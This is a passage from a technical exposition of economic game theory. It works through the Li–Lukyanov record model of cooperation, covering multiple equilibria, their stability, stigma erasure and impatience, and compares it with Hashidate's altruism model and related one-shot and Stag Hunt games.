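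G can't cross zero more than once between x = 0 and x = 1. The coefficient of x² is negative, so the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downward throughout. If G rose above zero and then fell below it before x = 1, it would keep falling and could not be positive at x = 1. Hence there is one interior equilibrium in addition to the two corners.

These three are also the only stationary equilibria when the two populations can use different cutoffs, as long as their honest shares are equal. A young player from A meets only people from B, both now and in old age, so A's best cutoff is T of B's cutoff. Likewise, B's best cutoff is T of A's. If A's cutoff were higher than B's, then B's best cutoff would be at least as high as A's, because T never falls when the expected cutoff rises. That contradicts the assumption, so the two cutoffs must be equal.

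Cooper and John give a general reason why several equilibria can exist only if expectations have a strong effect. In their game, as here, an equilibrium is a point where the best response equals what people expect others to do. Between two such points, the best response must rise by as much as the expectation does. So the actions must be strategic complements, and somewhere the best response must increase at least one-for-one with what others do. Cooper and John stress that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

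Near the interior equilibrium in the example, the share of people who want to cooperate rises by about three percentage points for each additional point of cooperation they expect from strategic players. An equilibrium where this response is more than one-for-one can never be the only one. Just below it, fewer people want to cooperate than expected, but the share who want to cannot fall below 0, so expectation and behavior must agree again at some lower cutoff. Just above it, more people want to cooperate than expected, but the share cannot exceed 1, so the two must also agree at some higher cutoff.

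### When there is only one equilibrium

When the temptation is smaller, there may be no honest share that allows multiple equilibria. For example, if b = 1.5, universal defection is an equilibrium when π is at most 1 − 1/1.5 = 1/3, and universal cooperation is an equilibrium when π is at least 1/2, so the two ranges don't overlap. When π is between 1/3 and 1/2, the curve G starts above zero and ends below it, crossing zero once, so there is a single interior equilibrium.

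With π = 0.4, for instance, A is 0.04, B is 0 and C is 0.24, so the equation is 0.04 = 0.24x² and x is about 0.41. If the honest share is 0.3, all strategic young players defect, and if it is 0.6, they all cooperate with clear partners. In a community with b = 1.5, people do not have to guess which convention the others follow, because π and b determine it.

At such a low b, there could be more than one equilibrium only if the curve started below zero, rose above it and fell below it again, which would add two interior equilibria to universal defection. A would have to be negative, which means π < 1 − 1/b, and B would have to be positive so that the curve rises at the start, which means π > 1/(1 + b). For b = 1.5, the honest share π would have to be both below 0.33 and above 0.4, which is impossible.

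An honest share can meet both conditions only if

1/(1 + b) < 1 − 1/b.

Multiplying by b(1 + b) turns this into b < b² − 1, or b² − b − 1 > 0. The positive solution of b² − b − 1 = 0 is (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. If b is at most the golden ratio, the model has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the honest share. If universal defection is an equilibrium, the curve starts at or below zero and only goes down. If it is not, the curve starts above zero and, because it is concave, crosses zero at most once.

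### High cooperation without full cooperation

Above the golden ratio, two interior equilibria can exist. Putting b = 1.9 and π = 0.47 into the formulas gives

A = 0.47 × (1 − 1.9 × 0.53) = −0.00329,

B = 0.53 × (2.9 × 0.47 − 1) = 0.19239,

C = 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.2491.

The expression under the root is about 0.0337, its square root is about 0.1837, and the solutions are

x = (0.1924 − 0.1837)/0.4982 ≈ 0.0175 and x = (0.1924 + 0.1837)/0.4982 ≈ 0.755.

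The solutions, about 0.0175 and about 0.755, are between 0 and 1, so both are equilibria. Universal defection, at 0, is also an equilibrium, because 0.47 is just below 1 − 1/1.9 ≈ 0.474. Universal cooperation is not, because fewer than half the players are honest.

The high-cooperation equilibrium can be checked in the original terms. If 75.5% of strategic young players cooperate, a clear record brings cooperation with probability 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.755 ≈ 0.870. The gain from cooperating with an honest partner is then 1 − 1.9 + 1.9 × 0.870 ≈ 0.753. Among 1,000 old players, 470 are honest and about 469 are strategic with a clear record, so the odds that a player with a clear record is honest are about 1 to 1. The best-response cutoff is therefore about 0.755, which matches the assumed 75.5%. The quarter of strategic players with the largest losses cheat because about half of the clear-record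 partners they meet will defect.

The low equilibrium passes the same test. If only 1.75% of strategic players cooperate, q is about 0.479, barely above the required 0.474, and the gain is about 0.011. The odds of honesty are 470 to 285, or 1.65, and multiplying the gain by these odds again gives about 0.0175.

In this community, honest players alone fall short of the required rate by less than half a percentage point. If strategic players expect no cooperation from each other, they all defect, but if they expect three quarters of the other strategic players to cooperate, three quarters of them do.

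For b = 1.9, multiple equilibria exist only when the honest share π is between roughly 0.443 and 0.474. Below this range, the expected rewards for a clear record are too small at every x, so universal defection is the only equilibrium. Above it, honest players alone make some cooperation worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is a high interior one. At π = 0.48, it is about 0.84.

A band of this kind exists for every b between 1.618 and 3. It always lies below an honest share of one half, so for b between 2 and 3 it is separate from the region where both corners are equilibria. With b = 2.2 and π = 0.48, the equilibrium shares of strategic young players who cooperate are 0, about 0.37 and about 0.74. For these temptations, a community with an honest minority can have one equilibrium where most strategic young players cooperate and another where none do.

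### What the correction to the model changed

Because Li and Lukyanov's first version kept the belief in a clear partner's honesty fixed at π, the odds of honesty were always π/(1 − π), and the best-response cutoff was

[π/(1 − π)] × (1 − b + bq(x)).

Since q(x) is a straight line in x, so is this, and the condition for an interior equilibrium was a linear equation with one solution:

x = π(1 − b + bπ) / [(1 − π)(1 − bπ)].

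For b = 3 and π = 0.6, the formula gives a cooperation rate of (−0.12)/(−0.32) = 0.375, but this is not an equilibrium under the corrected belief. Suppose people expect 37.5% of strategic young players to cooperate. Then, in every 1,000 old people, 150 of the 400 strategic players have a stigma and 250 are clear. The odds of honesty are therefore 600 to 250, or 2.4, instead of 1.5. The gain from cooperating with an honest partner is 0.25, and 60% of strategic players want to cooperate, more than the expected 37.5%.

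Both versions give the same conditions for the corner equilibria. At x = 1 nobody has a stigma, so the chance that a clear partner is honest is exactly π and the belief needs no correction. At x = 0 the belief was wrong, but the condition depends only on whether the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is positive, which b and π determine. Both corners are therefore equilibria in the same region, b > 2 and 1/2 < π < 1 − 1/b.

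The corrected odds are higher at every x below 1, so more strategic players want to cooperate whenever the gain is positive. This raises the best response, and the effect on an interior equilibrium depends on how the best response crosses the line where it equals the expectation. If it crosses from below, as at b = 3 and π = 0.6, the equilibrium moves to a lower x, from 0.375 to 0.239. If it crosses from above, as at b = 1.5 and π = 0.4, the equilibrium moves to a higher x, from 0.167 to 0.408.

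| Temptation b | Honest share π | Equilibria with the belief fixed at π | Equilibria with the corrected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.408 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 0 | 0, 0.0175, 0.755 |
| 1.9 | 0.48 | 0.126 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0, 0.375, 1 | 0, 0.239, 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

The largest differences are at b = 1.9. In the first version, each additional percentage point of expected cooperation always raised the best-response cutoff by b × π points, which is 0.91 at π = 0.48. A line with that slope is almost parallel to the line it has to cross, so a modest change in the odds of honesty moves the crossing from 13% of strategic players to 84%.

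The correction also overturned the first version's claim that the equilibrium is unique for every b between 1 and 2. The claim held for the linear equation, since a straight line crosses zero at most once and the two corner equilibria cannot both exist when b is below 2. The corrected curve bends and can cross zero twice, as it does for b = 1.9 and π = 0.47, so the equilibrium is unique for every honest share only up to b ≈ 1.618. Whether strategic players cooperate can therefore depend on their expectations even when the temptation is smaller than the payoff from two rounds of mutual cooperation.

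## Which of these equilibria last, and how much cooperation does each bring?

In an equilibrium, people's expectations match behavior exactly, but in practice expectations are always a little off. A community can stay only at a stable equilibrium, where people respond to small errors in their expectations in a way that brings behavior back. If the equilibrium is unstable, their responses move behavior further away.

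### Following an error through the generations

To trace an error, suppose that each generation of young players expects the next generation to behave as the last one did. The last generation's cutoff also determines how many of today's old players have a stigma, so young players have only one number to respond to. If the last generation used the cutoff x, this one uses T(x). For b = 3 and π = 0.6, the formula simplifies to

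T(x) = (0.72x − 0.12)/(0.24x + 0.16),

again limited to the range from 0 to 1. The table starts from four different expectations.

| Share of strategic young players first expected to cooperate | Share who cooperate in each following generation |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.115, 0 |
| 0.23 | 0.21, 0.15, 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.27, 0.34, 0.51, 0.88, 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.41, 0.69, 1 |

If people start by expecting 20% of strategic young players to cooperate, only 11.5% do. The next generation therefore expects 11.5%. At that level, a clear record brings cooperation less than two thirds of the time, and all strategic members of that generation defect. If people start by expecting 30%, each generation cooperates more than the one before, and the third cooperates fully.

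The interior equilibrium, at 0.239, is a tipping point. Expectations below it lead to universal defection, and expectations above it lead to universal cooperation. A community could stay there only if everybody expected exactly 23.9% cooperation. The two corner equilibria can withstand large errors in expectations. A community where all strategic players defect returns to defection even if people come to expect 20% cooperation, and one where they all cooperate recovers even if people come to expect only 30%.

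### Why the slope decides

Whether a small error grows or shrinks depends on the slope of T, the number of percentage points the best response changes when the expectation changes by one point. At the tipping cutoff the slope is about 3.05. An expectation that is one point too low therefore leads to cooperation that is about three points too low, which the next generation takes as its expectation, and so on until nobody cooperates. If the slope is between 0 and 1, errors shrink each generation and eventually disappear. At both corners the slope is 0, because cooperation can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

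If the curve T(x) has a slope above 1 where it meets the line T(x) = x, it crosses the line from below. The single crossing between two corner equilibria is always from below, because G changes from negative to positive there. So whenever universal defection and universal cooperation are both equilibria in Li and Lukyanov's model, the equilibrium between them is unstable.

A steep slope makes an equilibrium unstable even if people adjust their expectations slowly. Suppose each generation moves its expectation only halfway from the old value to the best response. With a slope of 3, an error of one point grows to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points. With a slope of 0.6, it shrinks to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 points.

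The assumption that people form expectations from the past matters more, because the instability of the interior equilibrium depends on it. Suppose instead that everyone could foresee the next generation's behavior perfectly, and that after a long period at 0.239 one generation used a cutoff of 0.25. It would do so only if it foresaw a cutoff of about 0.242 in the next generation. That generation would have to foresee 0.241, and the one after that 0.240. Because the best response is so steep, a tiny change in the expected future justifies a much larger change today, so a path on which all forecasts are correct returns to the interior equilibrium.

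Laboratory subjects do seem to learn in this way. In *Planar Beauty Contests* (Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko, 2019), groups of ten people guessed two numbers between 0 and 100 in each of 15 rounds. Subjects earned more the closer they came to two targets, which were calculated from the group's average guesses using equations that everybody knew. In one version, once the first number had settled at its equilibrium of 90, the target for the second was 1.5 times the average guess, minus 10. This gives an interior equilibrium at 20 and two more at 0 and 100, because guesses cannot go beyond those limits. The equilibrium at 20 is unstable because the slope of 1.5 is greater than 1.

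The average guess for the second number started at about 43, above the tipping point, and in the last round the median guess was 100. None of the four groups that played this version settled at 20, although it was the best outcome for everyone. At 20, each player would have hit both targets and earned 100 points a round. With everyone at 100, the target is 140, so each player misses by 40 and earns about 11 points.

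In another version the slope was −1.5, and all four groups reached the interior equilibrium. People who moved all the way to their best response each time would overshoot by more at every step, but adjusting only halfway shrinks an error of 1 to 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Anufriev and colleagues found that a model of gradual learning could explain which groups converged in all four versions of their game. Only positive slopes matter in Li and Lukyanov's model, because T never falls where a fall would change anyone's choice.

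The starting point also mattered in an earlier experiment designed to find such a dividing line. In *Adaptive Behavior and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck and colleagues (1997) had groups play a game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. They compared the groups' behavior with the predictions of fictitious play, a learning rule in which players respond to the average of what others have done so far. As predicted, small differences in starting conditions changed which equilibrium a group reached, and the results included examples of "coordination failure growing from small historical accidents". Neither experiment involved records or stigma, so they support the account of learning but do not test the reputation model.

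### A stable equilibrium with partial cooperation

Some interior equilibria last. With b = 1.9 and π = 0.47, the higher interior equilibrium, 0.755, lasts because the slope there is about 0.61, below 1. The slope at the lower one, 0.0175, is about 1.64, so it is a tipping cutoff.

If people expect half of the strategic young players to cooperate, the following generations cooperate at rates of 58%, 63%, 68% and 71%, rising toward 75.5%. If people expect all of them to cooperate, the rates are 89%, 83% and 80%, falling toward the same level. In the second case, some players defect because their possible loss is too large to risk in a population where fewer than half are honest. Once these players start to get stigmas, a clear record becomes better evidence of honesty, which helps stop the decline.

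Universal defection is also stable here if people come to expect 1% cooperation, but not if they come to expect 3%. Recovery from 3% would be slow. Cooperation rises to 4%, 5%, 7% and 10% in the next four generations and passes one half only in the tenth, so someone who observed the community for a few generations could easily conclude that it was stuck.

### How many young players actually cooperate?

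The cutoff x describes only strategic players who meet a clear partner. To find how many young players cooperate overall, we need to include the honest ones and allow for partners with a stigma, with whom nobody cooperates. A young player meets a clear partner with probability m and cooperates with such a partner with probability q, so the realized cooperation rate of young players is

R = m × q.

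In every equilibrium, all honest old players cooperate and all strategic ones defect, because every young partner has a clear record. The cooperation rate among old players is therefore π, and the rate for everyone is the average of R and π.

| b and π | Cutoff x | Stable? | Clear old partners, m | Young who cooperate with a clear partner, q | Young who cooperate, R | All players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
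| 3 and 0.6 | 0 | yes | 76% | 60% | 46% | 53% |
| 3 and 0.6 | 0.239 | no | 82% | 70% | 57% | 58% |
| 3 and 0.6 | 1 | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 1.9 and 0.47 | 0 | yes | 75% | 47% | 35% | 41% |
| 1.9 and 0.47 | 0.0175 | no | 76% | 48% | 36% | 42% |
| 1.9 and 0.47 | 0.755 | yes | 94% | 87% | 82% | 64% |

Even when every strategic player defects, about 46% of young players cooperate. Honest players make up 60% of the population, and they cooperate except with the 24% of old players who have a stigma. A survey that found a 46% cooperation rate therefore could not show that anyone was protecting a reputation.

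Cheating also persists in the cooperative equilibrium. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, a strategic old player exploits a young one in 40% of meetings. In the defecting equilibrium, one side exploits the other in 34% of meetings. A strategic young player cheats an honest old one in 24% of meetings, and a strategic old player with a clear record cheats an honest young one in almost 10%. Moving from defection to cooperation raises the share of meetings in which both cooperate from 36% to 60%, and lowers the share in which both defect from 30% to zero. However, only the young are then exploited, which they accept because they will be able to exploit the young when they are old.

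### Can more honest people mean less cooperation?

The table shows that cooperation in the interior equilibrium at b = 3 falls as the share of honest people rises, the opposite of what one would expect.

| Honest share π | Interior cutoff | R at the interior equilibrium | R if all strategic players defect | R if they all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.449 | 65% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.239 | 57% | 46% | 100% |
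| 0.65 | 0.059 | 53% | 50% | 100% |

As the honest share rises from 0.55 to 0.60, the interior cutoff falls by almost half and the realized cooperation rate falls from 65% to 57%. In the first version of their paper, Li and Lukyanov interpreted results like this as a possible loss of cooperation, and they listed the effect, which they called "honesty can backfire", as a main finding. They measured cooperation by the chance that a young player cooperates with a clear partner, which their equation put at 85% for an honest share of 0.55 and 75% for 0.60. In the revised version, they keep the falling curve but interpret it as a moving threshold, so that a larger honest share lowers the hurdle to full cooperation.

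We can compare the two interpretations by raising the honest share. Suppose a community with an honest share of 0.55 is at its interior equilibrium, where 45% of strategic young players cooperate. The honest share then rises to 0.60 while people still expect 45%. The best response is now for 76% to cooperate, and the next generation cooperates fully. Under the first interpretation, cooperation would instead fall to 24%, the new interior equilibrium, but that would require people to lower their expectations to 24% just when honest behavior had become more common.

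The second interpretation fits how communities behave away from equilibrium. If people expect 35% of strategic players to cooperate and 55% of players are honest, 23% of strategic players cooperate in the next generation and none after that. If 60% are honest, the same expectation leads 54% of strategic players to cooperate in the next generation, then 93%, then 100%. The extra honest players make a clear record more valuable, so the community needs fewer cooperative strategic players to pass the tipping point.

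A larger honest share must lower the tipping cutoff. At any given x, it makes a clear partner more likely to be honest and a clear record more likely to bring cooperation. Both effects raise T(x) wherever the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is positive, so the whole curve shifts up. The tipping cutoff, where the curve crosses the line T(x) = x from below, therefore moves left, and the stable interior equilibrium, where it crosses from above, moves right. At b = 1.9, increasing the honest share from 0.47 to 0.48 raises the stable interior equilibrium from 0.755 to 0.844 and realized cooperation from 82% to 88%.

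The same holds for many models in which actions are strategic complements. Echenique (2004), in *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities*, proved that some predictions in which behavior does not increase with a parameter must select unstable equilibria. *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle* adds that raising the parameter starts learning toward larger values, as happened in the first test above. An economist who finds that honesty lowers cooperation in such a model should therefore check whether the equilibrium is stable before drawing practical conclusions from the result.

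Lowering the tipping cutoff does not help a community whose members all expect strategic players to defect, unless it reaches zero. With b = 3, raising the honest share from 0.55 to 0.65 leaves every strategic player defecting, and realized cooperation rises from 41% to 50% only because there are more honest people. The cutoff reaches zero when the honest share passes two thirds. At a share of 0.68, even if nobody expects strategic players to cooperate, 27% of them do in the next generation and all of them do in the one after that, which raises realized cooperation from about 52% to 100%.

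Once strategic players cooperate, they continue to do so until the honest share drops below one half, where realized cooperation falls from 100% to about 37%. A temporary rise in the honest share could therefore have a lasting effect. If it rose from 0.55 to 0.68 for two generations and then returned to 0.55, a community that started out defecting would end up cooperating fully under the same payoffs.

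### Erasing stigmas

Many record systems delete old offenses. To study this, Li and Lukyanov let each stigma disappear with some probability ρ before its owner reaches old age. Young players who cheat an honest partner then get b now and still have a chance ρ of the clear record's payoff bq later. The gain from cooperating with an honest partner falls from 1 − b + bq to

1 − b + (1 − ρ)bq.

Clearing also makes a clear record weaker evidence of honesty, since some clear partners are now former cheats.

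Suppose everyone cooperates with clear partners, so that q = 1. With b = 3, the gain is 1 − 3ρ. The player with the largest loss, 1, still cooperates if 0.6 × (1 − 3ρ) is at least 0.4. This requires ρ ≤ 1/9, meaning that the system erases at most one stigma in nine. In general, full cooperation is an equilibrium only if ρ ≤ (2π − 1)/(πb), so a larger temptation lowers the amount of forgiveness compatible with full cooperation.

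Erasing fewer stigmas leaves full cooperation possible but harder to reach. Erasing 5% raises the tipping cutoff from 0.239 to about 0.42, and erasing 10% raises it to 0.76. When one in nine stigmas is erased, the cutoff reaches 1 and meets the cooperative equilibrium. Above that rate, universal defection is the only equilibrium left. Realized cooperation drops from 100% to about 47%.

The stable equilibrium at b = 1.9 and π = 0.47 is even more sensitive to erased stigmas. If the system erases 5% of them, the cutoff falls from 0.755 to 0.41 and realized cooperation falls from 82% to 59%. If it erases 6%, no strategic player cooperates.

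In the first version of their paper, Li and Lukyanov claimed that clearing never raises an equilibrium cutoff. This is true of stable equilibria, but clearing does raise the tipping cutoff. Under the formula in that same version, 5% clearing moves it from 0.375 to 0.61. The revised version restricts the claim to stable interior equilibria. The practical conclusion is the same, because a higher tipping cutoff also makes cooperation harder to achieve.

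Clearing a stigma has no benefit in this model because only strategic players get one and they remain strategic for life, so the stigma is always accurate. Erasing information can help when people change. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo study sellers whose quality varies over time and who receive feedback from buyers. When average quality is low, keeping records forever eventually makes the market break down, and hiding some information can keep trade going. It also matters who controls the erasing. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), players choose which signals about themselves to disclose, and this rules out cooperation if they live long enough.

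### Impatience

Discounting old age weakens cooperation in almost the same way. With a discount factor δ, the gain from cooperating with an honest partner is 1 − b + δbq. This is the same expression as for clearing, with δ in place of 1 − ρ, so the limit for full cooperation is the same. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, δ must be at least 8/9 (about 0.89). The only difference is that discounting does not affect what players can infer about a partner from a clear record.

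Whether 0.89 is demanding depends on how far apart the two encounters are. Someone who discounts the future by 2% a year values a payoff just under six years away at 0.89 of its size. At the same rate, a junior supplier who expects to become the established party in ten years would fall short of 0.89, even with no risk of leaving the trade before then.

Just below the limit, cooperation erodes gradually. Suppose δ is 0.88 and everyone has always cooperated. At first, only the 4% of strategic players with the largest losses have a reason to defect. Their defection makes a clear record worth a little less to everyone else, which gives the next group a reason to defect, and so on. In the following generations the share who cooperate falls to 92%, 87%, 82%, 76%, 68%, 56% and 35%, and then to zero.

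This also explains why the limits on clearing and impatience are so sharp at b = 3. A strategic player's gain from protecting her record depends heavily on how many others protect theirs, so a community that loses a few cooperators cannot settle at a slightly lower level of cooperation. At b = 1.9, where the slope at the high equilibrium is below 1, cooperation declines to a new stable level and collapses only if conditions worsen further.

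### Planning for the worst case

So far, strategic players have weighed the chance of meeting an honest partner against the chance of being exploited. Li and Lukyanov also consider players who follow a maximin rule, choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. Such a player might distrust any estimate of how many people are honest, or be unable to make one.

The worst case for a young player who cooperates is that her partner defects. She then loses ℓ but keeps her clear record, for a total of bq − ℓ. If she defects, she gets bq when her partner defects and b when her partner cooperates. Since q cannot exceed 1, her worst case is bq, which is better than bq − ℓ, so she defects. If she also assumes the worst about her partner in old age, she compares −ℓ with 0 and still defects. Every strategic player with a positive loss does the same, so none of them cooperate and only the defecting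 equilibrium remains. With b = 3 and π = 0.6, realized cooperation is 46%.

The result does not depend on the share of honest people in the population. A maximin player would defect against a clear partner even if 99% of the population were honest, so the rule is too extreme to describe most people. A young supplier who has dealt with a hundred buyers, all but one of them fair, has reason to give that experience some weight.

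Milder caution, in which players accept the record as evidence but reduce the odds that a partner with a clear record is honest, does less harm. At full cooperation with b = 3 and π = 0.6, the true odds are 1.5 to 1. If players cut the odds by a third, to 1 to 1, full cooperation remains an equilibrium. If they cut them by half, the best response is below the expected cutoff at every positive level, so universal defection is the only equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore break down among people who know the payoffs and correctly predict how others will treat a clear record, if they are pessimistic enough about their next partner.

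## Do self-fulfilling cutoffs need a reputation?

In Li and Lukyanov's record model, a strategic player's cutoff depends on how she expects strangers to treat her record later. Cutoffs that depend on what a player expects others to do also appear in models without records, even in games that two people play only once. Comparing the two kinds of model shows what a reputation adds.

### Private altruism in a single meeting

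In Hashidate's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cares about their own payoff plus α times the partner's payoff, where α measures altruism and only the player knows it. The exploitation loss ℓ is the same for everyone, and everyone knows it.

Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. If the partner does cooperate, cooperating costs her b − 1 and gives the partner 1 instead of −ℓ, a benefit of 1 + ℓ. If the partner defects, cooperating costs her ℓ and gives the partner b instead of 0. She therefore cooperates if her altruism is at least

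α = [q(b − 1) + (1 − q)ℓ] / [q(1 + ℓ) + (1 − q)b].

The numerator is her expected cost and the denominator is the partner's expected benefit. In equilibrium, q must equal the share of people whose altruism is above this cutoff.

The effect of a higher q depends on whether b − 1 or ℓ is larger. Economists call b − 1, the gain from cheating a cooperator, the temptation, and ℓ, the loss from being cheated, the fear. If fear is larger, a player with a more trustworthy partner gives up less by cooperating and benefits more from it, so the cutoff falls and more people cooperate. Their actions are strategic complements, and several equilibria are possible. If temptation is larger, a more trustworthy partner makes cheating more attractive, so the cutoff rises. The actions are then strategic substitutes, meaning that each player finds an action less attractive the more others take it. Hashidate proves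 that in this case there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

Hashidate's example of the second case corresponds to b = 2.25 and ℓ = 0.25, with altruism spread evenly between 0.11 and 1. In the only equilibrium, 57% of people cooperate. This is hard to reach by simple trial and error. If people expect 50% to cooperate, 64% do, and if they then expect 64%, only 50% do, so cooperation swings between the two rates. If people moved their expectation only halfway toward the latest cooperation rate each time, they would settle at 57% almost at once.

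In the example with several equilibria, b = 2, ℓ = 2 and altruism is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The cutoff is 1 when nobody is expected to cooperate, so nobody does, and 1/3 when everybody is expected to, so everybody does. Both outcomes are equilibria, but only full cooperation survives small changes in expectations. If people expect a share q to cooperate, the share who want to is 3q/(2 + q), which is larger than q for every q between 0 and 1. If people come to expect just 1% cooperation, 1.5% cooperate, then 2.2%, and the share keeps growing toward 100%.

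The result also depends heavily on how altruism is distributed. If altruism ran from 0 to 1, so that some people were completely selfish, the share who want to cooperate would be 2q/(2 + q), which is always below q, so universal defection would be the only equilibrium. If altruism ran from 0.5 to 0.8, there would be three equilibria, at 0%, about 37% and 100%, and the middle one would be a tipping point as in the record model. Lasting multiple equilibria are therefore possible when fear outweighs temptation, but only if people are similar enough that a change in expectations changes many people's choices at once.

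Hashidate believes this is the first proof that private information about altruism can by itself create several equilibria in a one-shot dilemma. Earlier models of private social preferences used more complex games. *Leadership in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Inequity-Averse Preferences* (Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro, 2014) lets each player choose between two times to act, so one can lead and the other follow. *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García) repeats the game a fixed number of times, and a player who does not care about fairness cooperates at first to pass for one who does.

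Existing evidence does not test Hashidate's claim. Hashidate discusses an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini with four versions that offered increasing rewards for mutual cooperation. In the units used above, b fell from 5 to 1.25 and cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. Temptation was larger than fear in the first three versions and equal to it in the last, so the theory allows only one equilibrium in each. Hashidate suggests running many separate groups with payoffs where fear exceeds temptation. If several equilibria exist, some groups should cooperate a lot and others very little, with few in between.

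### Why a record reverses the role of temptation

Large temptation rules out multiple equilibria in Hashidate's model, but in the record model it allows universal defection and universal cooperation to coexist as equilibria. Coexistence requires b > 2, and no strategic player's loss exceeds 1, so temptation is then larger than fear for every strategic player.

The two models differ in whose cooperation a player is thinking about. In a single meeting, she could exploit the same person she expects to cooperate, so expecting more cooperation makes cheating more attractive when b is high. In the record model, a young player who expects more cooperation from other strategic players expects her record to be more valuable later, but she doesn't expect to meet more people she can exploit today.

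A larger b therefore raises both the gain from cheating now and the value of a clear record later. The gain from cooperating with an honest partner is 1 − b + bq, where q is the expected cooperation. If q rises from 0.6 to 1, this gain grows by 1.2 when b = 3 and by 4 when b = 10, so a player's choice depends more on what she expects from others when the temptation is higher.

### When some partners may be honest

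Lukyanov and Li, who developed the record model, also study a game without records in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025). Two players meet once, and each may be honest, meaning that they always cooperate. A strategic player who defects against an honest partner incurs a moral cost m, such as guilt, and gets b − m instead of b. Because m is larger than b − 1, a strategic player would rather cooperate with someone she knows to be honest. Her exploitation loss is private, as in the record model.

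Let π be the probability that the partner is honest, and p the probability that a strategic partner cooperates. Cooperating instead of defecting brings a strategic player 1 + m − b if the partner is honest. If the partner is strategic, it costs her b − 1 when the partner cooperates and ℓ when the partner defects. She cooperates if her loss is at most

ℓ = [(π/(1 − π)) × (1 + m − b) − p(b − 1)] / (1 − p).

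In equilibrium, p must be the share of strategic players whose loss is below this cutoff.

Lukyanov and Li give an example with several equilibria, in which b = 3, m = 50 and losses are spread evenly between 0 and 8. If 5% of people are honest, the equation gives cutoffs of about 2.8 and 7.2, at which 35% and 90% of strategic players cooperate. There is also a third equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. The 90% equilibrium is again a tipping point. If people expect somewhat less cooperation than that, cooperation falls to 35%, where it stays because the moral cost still deters players with small losses.

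With these payoffs, there are three equilibria only when the honest share is between 4% and about 6%. Such a small share matters because the moral cost is fifty times the payoff from mutual cooperation. With m = 4, the range would be 50% to 61%.

Several equilibria can also exist only if some players have a loss above b − 1, meaning that their fear outweighs their temptation, much as in Hashidate's model. If losses went only up to 1, b would have to be below 2. The record model has both corner equilibria only when b is above 2, so with the same losses no value of b meets both conditions.

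If we set p to 0, because strategic old players never cooperate, and replace m with bq, the formula above becomes the record model's cutoff (with π replaced by the chance that a clear partner is honest). Losing a clear record thus works like a moral cost of bq. But the moral cost m is fixed, while bq rises when people expect more cooperation. This gives expectations a second way to affect behavior, one that works even when temptation is larger than fear for everyone. Lukyanov and Li suggest something similar when they sketch a version with many periods, in which the loss of future dealings replaces the moral cost.

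### Does it help to know how much a partner trusts you?

Lukyanov and Li mainly ask whether people cooperate more when they know each other's beliefs. In one version of their game, both players assign the same probability π to their partner being honest, and both know this. In the other, each player's belief is private, and the partner knows only how beliefs are distributed.

Their comparison assumes that b is at least 2 and that losses go up to 1, so the version with known beliefs has only one equilibrium. For b = 3 and m = 10, with private beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 100%, their equations give the following cooperation rates for strategic players.

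| Player's belief that the partner is honest | Both know they share this belief | Beliefs are private |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 0% |
| 15% | 58% | 0% |
| 18% | 80% | 63% |
| 19% | 89% | 100% |
| 20% or more | 100% | 100% |

Knowing each other's beliefs helps cooperation when trust is low and hurts it when trust is somewhat higher. When beliefs are private, a strategic partner cooperates 82% of the time on average, because most people are more trusting than the players in the first rows. A player with 10% trust therefore expects a strategic partner to be easy to exploit, and she defects. If she knew that the partner shared her low trust, she would expect cooperation only 33% of the time and have less to gain from cheating. At 19% trust, a strategic partner who is known to share her belief cooperates 89% of the time, so she has more to gain from cheating than when beliefs are private.

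Lukyanov and Li attribute the reversal to the game becoming more like a coordination game as trust increases. This happens in their general model, but it cannot explain the reversal in the table, because actions remain strategic substitutes until trust reaches (b − 1)/m, or 20%. Private beliefs already lead to more cooperation once trust reaches about 18.3%.

Over all levels of trust in this example, 88% of strategic players cooperate when beliefs are known and 82% when they are private. Lukyanov and Li find that private beliefs do better only when the moral cost is within a limited range, which depends on b and excludes very high costs.

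Trust can also backfire when the players' beliefs are known but different. If one player's trust is below (b − 1)/m and the other's is above it, making the trusting player more trusting leads the suspicious player to cooperate less, because the suspicious player expects the partner to cooperate more often and sees a better chance to exploit that.

Lukyanov and Li also state that private beliefs leave a single equilibrium however they are distributed. This is true in the example in the table, but not in general. Suppose the payoffs are as before, with b = 3, m = 50 and losses up to 8, and each person's private belief is between 4.5% and 5.5%. If all strategic players are expected to cooperate, even the least trusting player prefers to cooperate, since defecting would bring 0.75 instead of 1. In another equilibrium, about 35% of them cooperate. Adding a few people with very different beliefs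 changes these rates only slightly. Private beliefs remove multiple equilibria only if they are spread out enough that players can't closely guess each other's trust.

### What a second meeting adds

The Stag Hunt is a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hunter who is sure of the other's help prefers to cooperate. Jelnov, Tauman and Zhao (2020), in *Stag Hunt with unknown outside options*, make the value of the hare private. Mutual cooperation pays 1, cooperating alone pays 0, and defecting pays a player's outside option d, which only that player knows. (They also allow a small bonus for defecting against a cooperator, which the following examples leave out.)

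A player cooperates if d is at most the probability that the partner cooperates. If F(d) is the share of people whose outside option is at most d, an equilibrium cutoff must satisfy

d = F(d).

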